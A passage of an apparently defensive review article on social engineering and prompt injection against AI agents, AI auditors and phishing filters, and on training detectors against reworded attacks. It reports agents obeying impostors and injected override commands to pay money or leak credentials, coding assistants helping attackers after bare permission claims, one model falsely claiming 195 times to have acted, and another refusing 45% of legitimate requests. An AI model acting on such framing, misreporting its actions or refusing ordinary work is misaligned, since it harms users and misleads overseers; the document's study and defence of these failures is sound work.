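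The main measure in these experiments is D4, the *attack success rate*, which is the share of tasks in which the agent made an unauthorised payment or gave away credentials. It is calculated from the logs of the simulated apps, not from what the agent says.

He and colleagues ran each task twice, once with framing alone and once with framing plus explicit commands telling the agent to drop its safety rules. The framing was social engineering, meaning impersonation, pressure and invented circumstances. He and colleagues use "prompt injection" only for the explicit commands, but the social-engineering messages are also injections in the broader sense of the term.

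| Model | D4, Chinese, framing alone | D4, Chinese, with commands | D4, English, framing alone | D4, English, with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 66.2% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 27.5% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 70.6% | 39.4% | 46.2% |
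| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 76.9% | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 85.6% | 94.4% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Framing alone got every model to do some harm. Each figure is based on 160 tasks, so differences of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance, and many of the changes in the table are that small. Among the larger changes, adding commands nearly quadrupled D4 for GPT-5.4 in Chinese but more than halved it for Opus 4.6 in Chinese and GLM-5 in English.

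He and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 recognised the commands as an attack and became more guarded towards the whole conversation. This is plausible and resembles what Meincke and Shapiro saw when models noticed a persuasion tactic, but He and colleagues did not test it, and another of their measures complicates it. They recorded the turn at which each agent first identified the attack and kept refusing. With the commands added, Opus 4.6 reached this point earlier on average in Chinese (turn 36.0 instead of 39.2). GPT-5.4 did too (37.7 instead of 39.8), yet its D4 rose sharply, so spotting the attack sooner evidently isn't enough if the agent has already paid.

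For models whose D4 rose, the simplest explanation is that a command gives the attacker another way to succeed. An agent may follow a direct order even when the story doesn't persuade it, especially if it tends to carry out any instruction it reads. He and colleagues also argue that commands cut short the attacker's gradual increase from small payments to large ones, so that the agent either pays a little early on or refuses outright. This explanation fits the results for most of the models in Chinese. Qwen3-8B's D4 hardly changed, but its average loss per task fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891. The explanation doesn't fit the result for GPT-5.4, whose average loss rose from ¥53 to ¥496.

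He and colleagues go too far in concluding from these divergent results that resistance to social engineering and resistance to injected commands are independent abilities. Across the eleven models in Chinese, D4 with commands and D4 without them correlate at about 0.65, so models that resisted one condition tended to resist the other. The experiment also has no condition with commands alone, which it would need to measure resistance to injected commands separately.

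A low D4 can hide other faults. He et al. wrote matching tasks in which a real contact made a legitimate request, and GPT-5.4 refused 45.0% of them, so some of its resistance came from refusing requests whether or not they were legitimate. In the Chinese tasks, Opus 4.6 falsely claimed 195 times to have taken an action, such as calling the police. D4 counts an agent that only pretends to send money as safe, even though it is unreliable.

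Adding a safety prompt to GPT-5.4 reduced D4 in Chinese to 0.6% against framing alone, but only to 45.0% when the attacker also used commands. An evaluator who tested only one of these conditions would have badly misjudged the prompt. These results come from a simulation with one attacking model, and a different attacker might have found other weaknesses.

### Why models comply

Meincke and colleagues suggest two processes that could each make a model easier to persuade. Models learn from human text, in which people often defer to experts, return favours and side with their own group, so a model may learn that such cues come before agreement. Developers then train the model further on human ratings, and raters tend to reward polite, helpful and cooperative answers.

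None of the four studies can separate these processes, because all of them tested finished models. A researcher could separate them by giving the same prompts to one model before and after training on human ratings. If persuasion worked equally well both times, the ratings would not be the cause.

One observation suggests that framing works through patterns learned from human text. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan in an interview that a model was more likely to do something if the prompt said a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. Human writing contains many examples of people following other people and few of anyone following a poll of machines. However, a survey of people may just be better evidence that a request is acceptable, and the interview gives no figures.

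Meincke and colleagues also argue that the weakness must lie deeper than explicit reasoning, because persuasion still worked on models that reason before they answer. They ran all three models with reasoning switched on, so they can't tell how much it reduced compliance. Reasoning may have prevented much of the compliance, but not all of it.

Another possibility is that the models can't tell who is entitled to ask. The right answer to a medical question can depend on whether a patient or a student is asking, and a model usually can't check. A framing would then work because it supplies information that would matter if it were true, and the model mistakenly believes it. This explains Buskila's main result well. Blunt commands give no information about who is asking or why, and they had little effect under the main judge.

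Misjudged entitlement explains the other experiments less well. Praising a model or doing it a favour doesn't entitle anyone to instructions for making a drug, yet both raised compliance a little in the Pennsylvania study. In Rashidi's scenarios, the most effective framing gave the agent a new role and offered no evidence that the user had agreed to anything. The neutral instruction gave no reason, but GPT-4o mini still obeyed it in 5 of 20 scenarios. Those five cases look more like a failure to separate data from instructions than a misjudgement about entitlement.

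The social-engineering study comes closest to testing ambiguity, because in half of its tasks the agent could check the attacker's story, for example by calling the relative the attacker was impersonating. D4 rose sharply in the tasks where the agent could not check, and He et al. conclude that being able to check is the main defence. But in those tasks the attacker also knew much more about the user and made a longer series of requests, so any of the three changes could have caused the rise.

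The agents also verified, on average, only about 14.5% of the claims that called for checking in the Chinese tasks. Many of the failures therefore happened because the agent didn't make a call that could have settled the question. Training seems able to change this, at least in simulation. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on simulated attacks, with rewards for checking claims and penalties for dangerous actions, and its D4 in Chinese fell from 84.3% to 38.8%. The trained model refused only 5.0% of the legitimate requests and completed 77.5% after verifying them. Training could not have produced both results if attacks and legitimate requests were impossible to tell apart.

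## Observations from deployed systems and recovered attacker logs

Real attackers also tell models stories that nobody checks, and some have left records of the models' replies. Security companies publish what they find in these records and in the traffic they screen. This evidence is valuable because it comes from attacks that researchers did not stage. But a company rarely knows how many attacks it missed, so its reports are much better evidence that people try a method than of how often it works.

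### Claims of permission in attackers' logs

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the network company Cisco, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs left by people who had used AI for hacking, fraud and searching for software flaws. The logs came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. People use these applications to have a model write and run code, and the applications save the user's prompts on the machine. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed the logs online through their own security mistakes.

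Talos found that the user usually just claimed to be allowed to do the work, "and the model complied". It found no elaborate disguises. The attacker here is the assistant's own user, so most of these cases are jailbreaks rather than injections. Talos calls the results a failure of guardrails, by which it means the models' own refusals. It does not report on any separate detector, so the logs are evidence about whether models comply but don't show how often a detector would miss such requests.

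One case comes close to a before-and-after comparison. An operator was building a system that mailed tens of millions of old addresses to find out which ones still worked. The model objected that many recipients had never signed up and that the subject lines would mislead them. The operator then claimed, without evidence, that the addresses belonged to former users of his own service. The model dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses belonged to other companies' customers.

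Even so, the operator had already argued the legal side and won a partial concession, so the claim may not have been the only reason the model complied. In most of the other cases, nobody knows what the model would have done without a claim. MedGemma answered 29% of Buskila's disallowed questions with no framing, so compliance after a claim doesn't prove that the claim caused it.

The details are more mixed than the headline finding. One user ran a denial-of-service operation, which floods a target with traffic. The model increasingly resisted helping, but only after writing the basic tool. Another user switched from a model that refused to an uncensored one. Across 64 sessions from a third operation, the assistant refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but in other sessions it carried out active attacks after a brief claim of ownership. Models often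 asked for proof of permission when users' bug-hunting looked doubtful.

Talos does not give the number of logs or count the requests that models refused and carried out, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Even full counts would not give a reliable rate, because the logs are not a random sample of attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers claim permission and the model complies with 200 of them. Those 200 keep working, and 10% later expose their logs. Most of the other 800 give up, and only 1% of the 800 expose theirs. Researchers would find 20 logs with compliance and 8 without, and would calculate a success rate of 71% when the true rate is 20%.

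The bias could also run the other way, since a user who argues with a refusing model leaves a longer record than one who gets everything at once. Talos then chose cases to illustrate a range of activity, which is sensible for a threat report but makes the sample more selective. For one case, it had recovered only the user's instruction files and the resulting tools and output, with no conversation.

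Some of the claims may also have been true. Talos concedes that it often could not tell whether someone testing a system was working for a client, and a model that helps a genuine tester has not failed. Refusing everyone can also block legitimate work. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes how, in July 2026, a cloud model refused to analyse forensic data that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, needed during a breach. A prompt's wording can't prove who owns a server, so someone has to verify permission outside the model.

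### Comments addressed to an AI auditor

Cloudflare lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its network, and automated systems look for abusive ones. In March 2026 its threat-intelligence team found scripts with comments meant to reassure an AI auditor. One script contained thousands of lines of these comments, in several languages. Computers ignore comments when they run a program, so the text's only purpose was to influence a reader.

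Biswas tested this situation in the laboratory, where a short statement vouching for the content misled an LLM judge only some of the time. There is no protected model behind the auditor, so the attack needs only a wrong verdict to succeed. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) does not say how many scripts carried such comments or whether any escaped detection because of them, so the discovery shows only that somebody thought the method worth trying.

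Cloudflare then tested whether this works. The researchers took 100 scripts that its production rules had already blocked, about half of them for phishing, and added reassuring comments in varying amounts and in five languages. They asked seven unnamed models whether each version was malicious. Three were flagship ("frontier") models and four were cheaper, faster ones.

| Model | Detected without comments | With a moderate number | With a very large number |
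|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

A moderate number of reassuring comments lowered detection in two models, left it unchanged in one and raised it in four. Average detection across the seven barely changed, from 68% to 67%. With a very large number of comments, the average rose to about 75%, apparently because the models treated so much reassurance as a sign of fraud.

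The fall from 90% to 67% is too large to attribute to chance, assuming one verdict per script. The fall from 72% to 67% and the smaller rises could easily be due to chance. An operator using the first of the cheaper models would still have had a serious problem. That model was the best of the seven on untouched scripts, so an operator who tested without the comments would have had reason to choose it.

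Cloudflare's totals do not quite match its description of the test. It reports 18,400 calls, but running seven models on 23 versions of each of 100 scripts would take 16,100. Eight models would take exactly 18,400. The pooled results also include 789 usable verdicts on the original scripts, although seven models judging each script once could produce only 700. The pooled figures may include a model that the report does not list. The discrepancy does not affect the rates in the table, but it is a reason to prefer them to the pooled figures.

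File size affected detection far more than wording did. When the scripts had no comments, the models caught at least 94% of those in the two smallest size groups, which made up just over half of the set, but only 17.6% of those in the largest, which made up a third. Adding a moderate number of comments changed the detection rate by at most about seven percentage points in any size group, and the group with the biggest change contained three scripts.

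Large scripts often bundle a lot of harmless library code, which can hide the few malicious lines. Cloudflare also had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models' input limits, so in some cases the malicious lines may never have reached the model. Improving the model's judgement would not fix that. The comparison of sizes is less controlled than the comparison of comments, because the same script appears with and without comments, while small and large scripts are different programs. Other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

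The same problem undermines one of Cloudflare's main claims, that comments work best when they make up a certain share of the file. The same number of comments makes up a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, and detection varied greatly with file size even without added comments. Sorting the verdicts by share therefore partly sorts them by size. To separate the two effects, Cloudflare would have to report the effect of share among scripts of similar size.

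The experiment had no harmless scripts either, so it can't show whether heavy commenting made the models better at spotting malicious code or just more likely to flag any script. Cloudflare also didn't test neutral comments, as Biswas did with neutral padding, so some of the changes may come from extra text of any kind. Translating the comments into Russian raised one model's detection rate from 68% to 82%, which suggests that the models were responding to more than what the comments claimed.

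Two of the frontier models also sometimes returned garbled answers or refusals when the script contained a very large number of comments. If an automated system lets a script run when the model gives no verdict, the result is as bad as if the model had been deceived. Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads the code, which would prevent this particular trick whether or not the model can recognise it.

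### Phishing emails padded with harmless text

In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* (May 2026), Bertiger and Wescott of the email-security company Sublime Security describe phishing emails that contain long passages of harmless text, hidden from the recipient but present in the message's code. One example is a fake cloud-storage notice padded with a shoe company's newsletter, and the other is a fake health-insurance announcement padded with an excerpt from a romance novel.

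Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but the hidden text contains no instruction for a model to follow. It is meant to make a filter misjudge the email, much like the harmless text that Hashmi and colleagues added to attacks on their own detector. A detector trained to find unauthorised instructions would therefore find none in the romance novel text.

Sublime's filters caught both emails. For the first, the company lists signals including brand impersonation, urgent language, suspicious links and a sender who had never written to the recipient. Padding doesn't remove these signals, and it can outweigh them only in a filter that adds up evidence from the whole text. Wescott told IT Brew, a technology news site, that Sublime had seen "a few dozen" unique cases that week but "did not see it work".

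The senders may not have been targeting AI, since an attacker trying to get past an old-fashioned filter would send much the same message. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, describes attackers using hidden text against keyword filters and software that identifies an email's language. Sublime's own automated analyst described the stories in the second email as an attempt to evade "spam filters".

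Talos calls the effect of hidden text on email defences "underexplored". Its researchers showed that adding a small amount of hidden text to a phishing email could change how GPT-4o mini classified the email's intent, from neutral to positive. They chose the example themselves and tested the model alone, whereas a working filter would also check the sender and the links. The test therefore shows that the method can mislead one component, but it doesn't show that the email would have been delivered.

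Sublime later found an attempt more clearly aimed at AI. In June, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) described a phishing campaign whose emails contained text imitating an AI assistant's internal context. Sublime's filters flagged those emails too.

Attempts like these are easily misreported as successes. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* covers the two emails that Sublime had caught. In July, another email-security company, Barracuda, reported detecting more than a million padded phishing emails since April in *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026). The OECD's incident database entry, *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), describes these detected emails as having evaded security. The entry's summary,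 which is labelled as AI-generated, adds that AI defences "fail to detect the threats effectively".

### Searches that find only blunt attacks

Bertiger and Wescott also report that fewer than 1% of the prompt injections they see use the familiar order to ignore earlier instructions. By contrast, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found that 99% of injections on the web directly tried to override the model's task (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*).

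Much of the contrast comes from how each group searched, although email and web pages also differ and Sublime counts padding as injection. Khodayari and colleagues had 1.2 billion web addresses to examine, and running a machine-learning detector on all of them would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of known injections, including many variants of the familiar override. This search could not have found a politely worded request that used none of those phrases.

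The researchers checked the matches carefully and discarded about half, mostly pages that merely discuss prompt injection. Their final set of 15,387 is therefore probably a reliable list of blunt injections. But checking couldn't recover pages that never matched, so the 99% figure doesn't show that website owners rarely use softer wording.

Khodayari and colleagues found confirmed injections in 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages in the main archive, or about eight in every million. They also tested how often models obeyed the injections, in 5,200 trials with 13 models asked to summarise pages. Smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the injections when they received a page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, models obeyed between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are for blunt injections against models with no detector in front of them. Many of the injections came from website owners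 trying to deter automated visitors, not from criminals.

Google searched the same public archive for a study published in April 2026. It also started from common phrases, and acknowledges that the method "might miss uncommon signatures". It found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. This figure covers only the kinds of attack the search could recognise, so it would understate the increase if some attackers moved to ordinary wording over those months.

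### How many attacks get through

A deployed filter's miss rate is m / (c + m), where c is the number of attacks it caught and m is the number it missed. Barracuda's report puts c at more than a million. The miss rate would be about 1% if the company missed 10,000 similar emails and about 50% if it missed another million, and the report doesn't rule out either figure. An increase in c could mean more attacks, a better filter or both.

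Sublime's statement that it did not see the method work has the same limitation. An email that fooled the filter would have reached the inbox as ordinary mail, and the company would have learned of it only if a recipient complained or someone rechecked the email. The statement means those emails should not be cited as successes, but it is weak evidence that the method fails.

Cloudflare's experiment avoids this problem for its 100 scripts because the researchers knew in advance that all of them were abusive. They knew this because the company's own blocking rules had caught every one, so the test excludes scripts that escaped those rules. Those may be the scripts that an AI auditor also finds difficult.

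Commercial interests make the gap harder to fill. A security company benefits when a threat looks serious and its product looks able to stop it, so it has more reason to report newly caught attacks than to publish a miss rate. Sublime's posts invite readers to book a demonstration, Barracuda's recommends its own email protection, and the Talos article on hidden text offers a free trial. The examples these companies publish will mostly be ones their products handled well, though that is no reason to think the companies invented them, and they show them in some detail. Cloudflare's report is less favorable to automated auditing than most, since it shows that models missed about a third of the malicious scripts even without comments.

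A company could estimate m by having people check a random sample of the messages its filter delivered. Attacks are rare, so the sample would have to be large. If one delivered email in 10,000 is a padded phishing attempt, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 to find 30. User complaints are easier to collect, but they include only the attacks somebody noticed, and people are less likely to recognize a polite, believable email as an attack than a crude one.

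Laboratory tests can measure the share of attacks a detector misses because the experimenter makes the attacks and knows how many there are. In a university poster, Liu (2026) reports that a phishing detector caught 99.7% of the original emails, between 95.9% and 99.0% after harmless-looking words were added, and 88.0% after a language model rewrote the emails in polished, professional prose. Rewriting thus raised the miss rate from 0.3% to 12%, more than the added words did. Criminals may not write as Liu's model did, so a filter's miss rate on their emails could be higher or lower.

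## Training and testing classifiers against reworded attacks

Liu's detector missed more phishing emails after a language model rewrote them in a professional style. A developer can generate similar rewrites before an attacker does and train the detector on them. The aim is a detector whose classifications don't depend on how polite a message is. Training can bring a classifier closer to that, but it can also replace one shortcut with another, and a detector that handles the rewordings it trained on may still fail on rewordings from another source.

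### Balancing tone across both labels

The invented training set used earlier had 1,000 harmless messages, 400 of them with "please", and 1,000 attacks, 50 of them with it. That gave the word a weight of about −2.5. The usual remedy is *augmentation*, which means adding altered copies of the training examples. Suppose the developer writes each attack in two versions, one with "please" and one without, and labels both as attacks. There are now 2,000 attacks, half of them with the word. If the harmless messages stay as they were, the weight becomes

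w = ln[(1000/400) / (1000/600)] = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.4

The word "please" used to count as evidence against an attack, but now counts slightly as evidence for one. Polite wording therefore no longer helps attackers avoid detection, but it makes harmless messages slightly more likely to be flagged.

The developer also has to rewrite the harmless messages to bring the weight on "please" to zero. If every harmless message also appears in both a polite and a blunt version, "please" occurs in half of each class and doesn't help the detector tell them apart. Without blunt harmless messages, the detector can still learn to treat orders as a sign of attack. Karne's filter had the same problem with indirect wording until he added harmless requests at matching levels of directness.

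A single word is easy to balance between attacks and harmless messages, but a neural classifier can pick up other traces of the rewriting. If a language model writes the polite attacks and people write the polite harmless messages, the classifier may learn to recognise the model's style. The same person or model should therefore write both.

The label must also still be correct after the rewrite. A paraphrase that turns an instruction into a remark about an instruction is no longer an attack, and labelling it as one trains the classifier to flag such remarks. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which covers the related task of detecting AI-written text, keeps a paraphrase only if its similarity score with the original is at least 0.85. In preliminary tests, lower cut-offs let through rewrites that changed the meaning, while higher ones removed most of the useful variety.

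### Hard negatives from a detector's own mistakes

Some harmless messages contain words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore" in a question about a compiler warning. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test of such messages called NotInject. To find trigger words, they compared how often words occur in attacks and in ordinary prompts, then had a language model and three people discard irrelevant ones. They asked GPT-4o mini to write harmless sentences with the rest. The test has 339 sentences, with equal numbers containing one, two and three trigger words. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the sentences, and ProtectAI-v2 flagged 43%.

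Li and Liu's own detector, InjecGuard (later renamed PIGuard), is a DeBERTa classifier that learns from its own false alarms. After an ordinary round of training, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They used GPT-4o mini to write 1,000 harmless texts containing combinations of those tokens, added the texts to the training data and trained the classifier again from scratch.

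They also used augmentation, adding 435 attacks in formats such as emails, tables and web pages. The table shows what each step did.

| Training data | Attacks caught | Trigger-word sentences flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 70.2% | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| With added attacks | 76.0% | 35.7% | 18.6% |
| With hard negatives | 71.6% | 10.6% | 15.3% |
| With both | 77.4% | 12.7% | 14.3% |

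Adding attacks alone improved detection but raised false alarms on trigger words by 11 points, much as the arithmetic for "please" would predict. However, 435 examples are very few in a set of about 77,000, and each row gives a single result, so some of the change may come from random variation between training runs. The hard negatives had a larger effect, and most of that effect remained when they were combined with the added attacks. The classifier had to be retrained from scratch. When Li and Liu only continued training the old classifier on the new examples, it still flagged 31.9% of the trigger-word sentences.

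The NotInject result probably overstates how well InjecGuard performs. GPT-4o mini wrote both the test sentences and the hard negatives in the training data, using the same prompt, so the detector may partly have learned what that model's harmless sentences look like. InjecGuard also wrongly flagged 14.3% of other harmless prompts, which is far too many for most applications, and it caught few attacks when Jacob and colleagues limited its false-positive rate to 1%.

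The token check detects only words that wrongly raise the score. It would miss "please" if that word lowered the score, because the classifier would correctly label the word on its own as harmless. To find words that hide attacks, a developer would have to add each candidate word to known attacks and see whether their scores fall. The developer would then train the classifier on attacks that contain those words, labelled as attacks.

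### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

Augmentation tells a detector that two versions of a message have the same label. A *consistency loss* directly penalises it for giving them different scores. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, use this form:

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Here pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i, n is the number of paraphrases, and p̂ is a target calculated from all their scores. The loss is zero only if every paraphrase scores exactly p̂. A developer who has labels would normally combine it with the usual training loss:

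total loss = label loss + λL

The constant λ sets the weight given to consistency. The label loss is important because a detector that gives every message the same score is perfectly consistent but cannot distinguish injections from harmless messages.

Suppose a detector scores two versions of an attack at 0.90 and 0.80, and a polite version at 0.10. With the average as the target, p̂ is 0.60 and the loss is (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50)/3, or 0.33. Training on this loss alone raises the polite version's score to 0.60 but lowers the other two to the same value. The detector then catches all three versions if the threshold is 0.5, but none if it is 0.7, where it previously caught two.

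Pinneri and Louizos ran into a similar problem with content filters that score a model's answers. They trained the filters using only the consistency loss, without human labels, and when the target was the average score, the filters drifted towards labelling everything safe. They therefore chose the target according to how the scores were spread. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target comes from the less safe group, and vice versa. When the scores are spread evenly, the target is slightly on the cautious side of the middle.

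That worked better, but in the second case the training target follows the majority verdict. If a filter detects a harmful answer in only one of its wordings, training may teach it to miss that one as well. Consistency training without labels can extend a filter's usual verdict to unusual wordings, but it can't correct that verdict if it is wrong.

Pinneri and Louizos tested six filters, two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They counted an answer as flipped if at least one paraphrase of it changed the filter's verdict. Training reduced the flip rate for ordinary paraphrases by 58% on average. Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by one to three points for five filters and hardly changed for the sixth.

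They then tried styles that were not in the filters' training data, including legal jargon and pirate talk. The table covers only answers that a filter originally classified with confidence, meaning a safety score of at most 0.25 or at least 0.75.

| Filter | "Unsafe" verdicts flipped, before | After | "Safe" verdicts flipped, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 58% | 37% | 6% | 10% |
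| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 85% | 27% | 13% | 17% |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 20% | 17% | 19% | 27% |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 27% | 17% | 49% | 30% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 42% | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 55% | 25% | 12% | 10% |

Changes from "unsafe" to "safe", which let harmful text through, became rarer for all six filters. Changes from "safe" to "unsafe" became more common for three of them. The "unsafe" figures are probably based on few answers, since several match simple fractions such as 3/11 and 1/6.

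The paraphrases are another weakness. The small language model that wrote them also judged whether they kept the original meaning. The model was tested on a standard set of sentence pairs with the same cut-off, and of the pairs it accepted, people had rated only 64% as nearly equivalent. In one published paraphrase pair, one sentence is about keeping everyone out and the other is about keeping unauthorised people out, so a filter could reasonably score them differently.

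Pinneri and Louizos studied natural variation in a model's answers and say explicitly that they did not study attacks. The 2026 work does not cover polite injections either. *DeBERTa-ConPara* uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the classifier's internal representations of two paraphrases together and pushes those of differently labelled texts apart. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) applies consistency training to the protected model, so it measures compliance, not detection. It trains the model to ignore injected text by keeping its activations stable. The paper reports that this withstood an adapting attacker better than a method that trains only the model's written answers. Nobody seems to have trained a prompt-injection detector with a consistency loss and then measured how many polite attacks it misses.

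### Good results at home and weaker results elsewhere

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) built test sets of reworded attacks and hard negatives for six kinds of assistant, including ones for shopping, travel and Python programming. GPT-4o reworded known attacks to make them less conspicuous, and each attack is placed inside a plausible request for that assistant. The hard negatives are harmless requests that contain trigger words from NotInject.

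CaptureGuard consists of separate DeBERTa classifiers for three of the assistants, each trained on examples of this kind plus the public data behind InjecGuard. On their own test sets, these classifiers missed at most 0.15% of attacks and flagged at most 2.05% of harmless messages. GPT-4o, used as a judge on the same three assistants, missed 7% to 16% of attacks and flagged 3% to 9% of harmless messages.

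CaptureGuard did much worse on other datasets. It caught 54.8% of the injections from BIPIA, compared with 68.3% for InjecGuard, and wrongly flagged 21.0% of the benign prompts in NotInject, compared with 12.7%. Kholkar and Ahuja call this effective generalisation, which seems to overstate the result. CaptureGuard missed 0.15% of the attacks in the CAPTURE test set and 45% of those in BIPIA, so it has mostly learned to detect CAPTURE's attacks. GPT-4o wrote CAPTURE's training and test examples to the same plan, so near-perfect scores on that test were to be expected. BIPIA also contains indirect injections, whereas CAPTURE covers only direct ones, and CaptureGuard was trained on inputs of at most 64 tokens.

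The direct comparison with InjecGuard on CAPTURE's own data is best ignored. For five of the six assistants, InjecGuard supposedly missed at least 98% of attacks and flagged at least 98% of harmless messages. Reversing its answers would make nearly all of them correct, so someone may have swapped the labels.

In *PromptShield*, Jacob and colleagues separated training and test data more carefully. The messages come from different datasets, and the phrases that introduce the injected task also differ, with ten for training and eleven for testing. Seven of the eleven test phrases contain "please", so at least in this benchmark the word is no sign that a message is harmless. Most of those seven phrases are not subtle, though, because they also tell the model outright to drop its earlier task.

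One experiment used only harmless messages from applications, not chatbot conversations, to set the thresholds. Detection fell from 95.40% at a false-positive rate of 1% to 65.55% at 0.1%. Across all harmless messages, including conversations, the same thresholds gave false-positive rates of 1.27% and 0.13%. The stricter threshold, which a busy service might need, therefore missed about a third of the attacks, even though they were fairly blunt.

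The amount of training data mattered most at strict thresholds. Cutting the training set from 20,000 examples to 1,000 lowered AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.981, but it lowered detection at a 0.1% false positive rate from 65.3% to 28.1%. Model size mattered too. A DeBERTa classifier trained on the same data caught 43.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 94.8% for the version based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

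Training on more varied harmless examples lowered detection. Leaving chatbot conversations out of training raised detection on application data at the 0.1% setting from 65.6% to 75.1%, but more than doubled the share of conversations flagged, from 0.18% to 0.38%. A developer who adds polite and blunt harmless messages should expect a similar trade-off and measure both detection and false alarms. An operator whose detector never sees chats may prefer the version trained without them.

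### Constitutional Classifiers

The most extensively tested classifiers of this kind are content filters that Anthropic trained to stop jailbreaks that would extract detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a written list of restricted and permitted kinds of content. The list supplies harmful examples as well as harmless ones close to the boundary, such as explaining school chemistry.

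A language model wrote requests and answers for every category. The researchers made more examples by paraphrasing these, translating them and applying known jailbreak techniques, keeping the original labels. They also had a model invent new attacks and added a large pool of ordinary harmless prompts. One classifier checked what the user typed, and another checked the protected model's answer as the model wrote it and could cut the answer off partway.

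The researchers tested an early version by inviting 405 people to break it, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Some extracted part of the information, but none found a single strategy that got the model to answer all ten target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Because participants could revise their attacks after each failure, the test provides much stronger evidence than a fixed list of jailbreaks would.

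But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In automated tests, a later version refused over 95% of jailbreaks held back from training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, people had tested the robustness of the earlier version, not the one with the low refusal rate.

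*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute. A probe on the protected model's activations scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The older design judged answers alone, so it could miss answers whose meaning depended on the prompt. The researchers compare four designs and count a *high-risk vulnerability* when one attack gets answers to more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

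| Design | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the second, but the gain in robustness is less certain. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a lower rate than 13 in 695,000, but a one-sided exact test on those counts gives p ≈ 0.15, so chance could explain the difference. Attempts by different people also aren't equivalent. For the third design, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks that the paid participants had not.

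Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%. But their own copy of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the new architecture.

These results show that synthetic rewordings can be part of a strong filter that is practical to run. They don't apply directly to prompt injection, because an injection may not involve any forbidden subject that a constitution could list.

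### A sound test of politeness

To test whether polite wording helps attacks evade a detector, an experimenter should write each attack in a neutral and a polite version, and do the same for a set of harmless messages. The pairs should come from sources and writers that contributed nothing to the detector's training. Otherwise, the test may only repeat CAPTURE's result on its own data. The experimenter should set the detection threshold beforehand on separate harmless messages and keep it fixed.

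People who don't know the detector's scores then check each pair for meaning and function. Both versions must request the same action on the same target, and the polite one must not add a reason, a role or a deadline, since any of those would change the framing. The test should separately record whether the protected model complies with each version. Discarding polite attacks because a model ignored them would hide the fall in compliance that Biswas observed after rewording. Courtesy also lengthens a message, so a third version padded to the same length with neutral filler would be a useful control.

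Suppose the experimenter has 200 pairs of attacks. In 160 of them the detector gives both versions the same verdict. In 30 it catches the neutral version and misses the polite one, and in 10 it does the reverse. The miss rate has risen by

(30 − 10) / 200 = 10 percentage points

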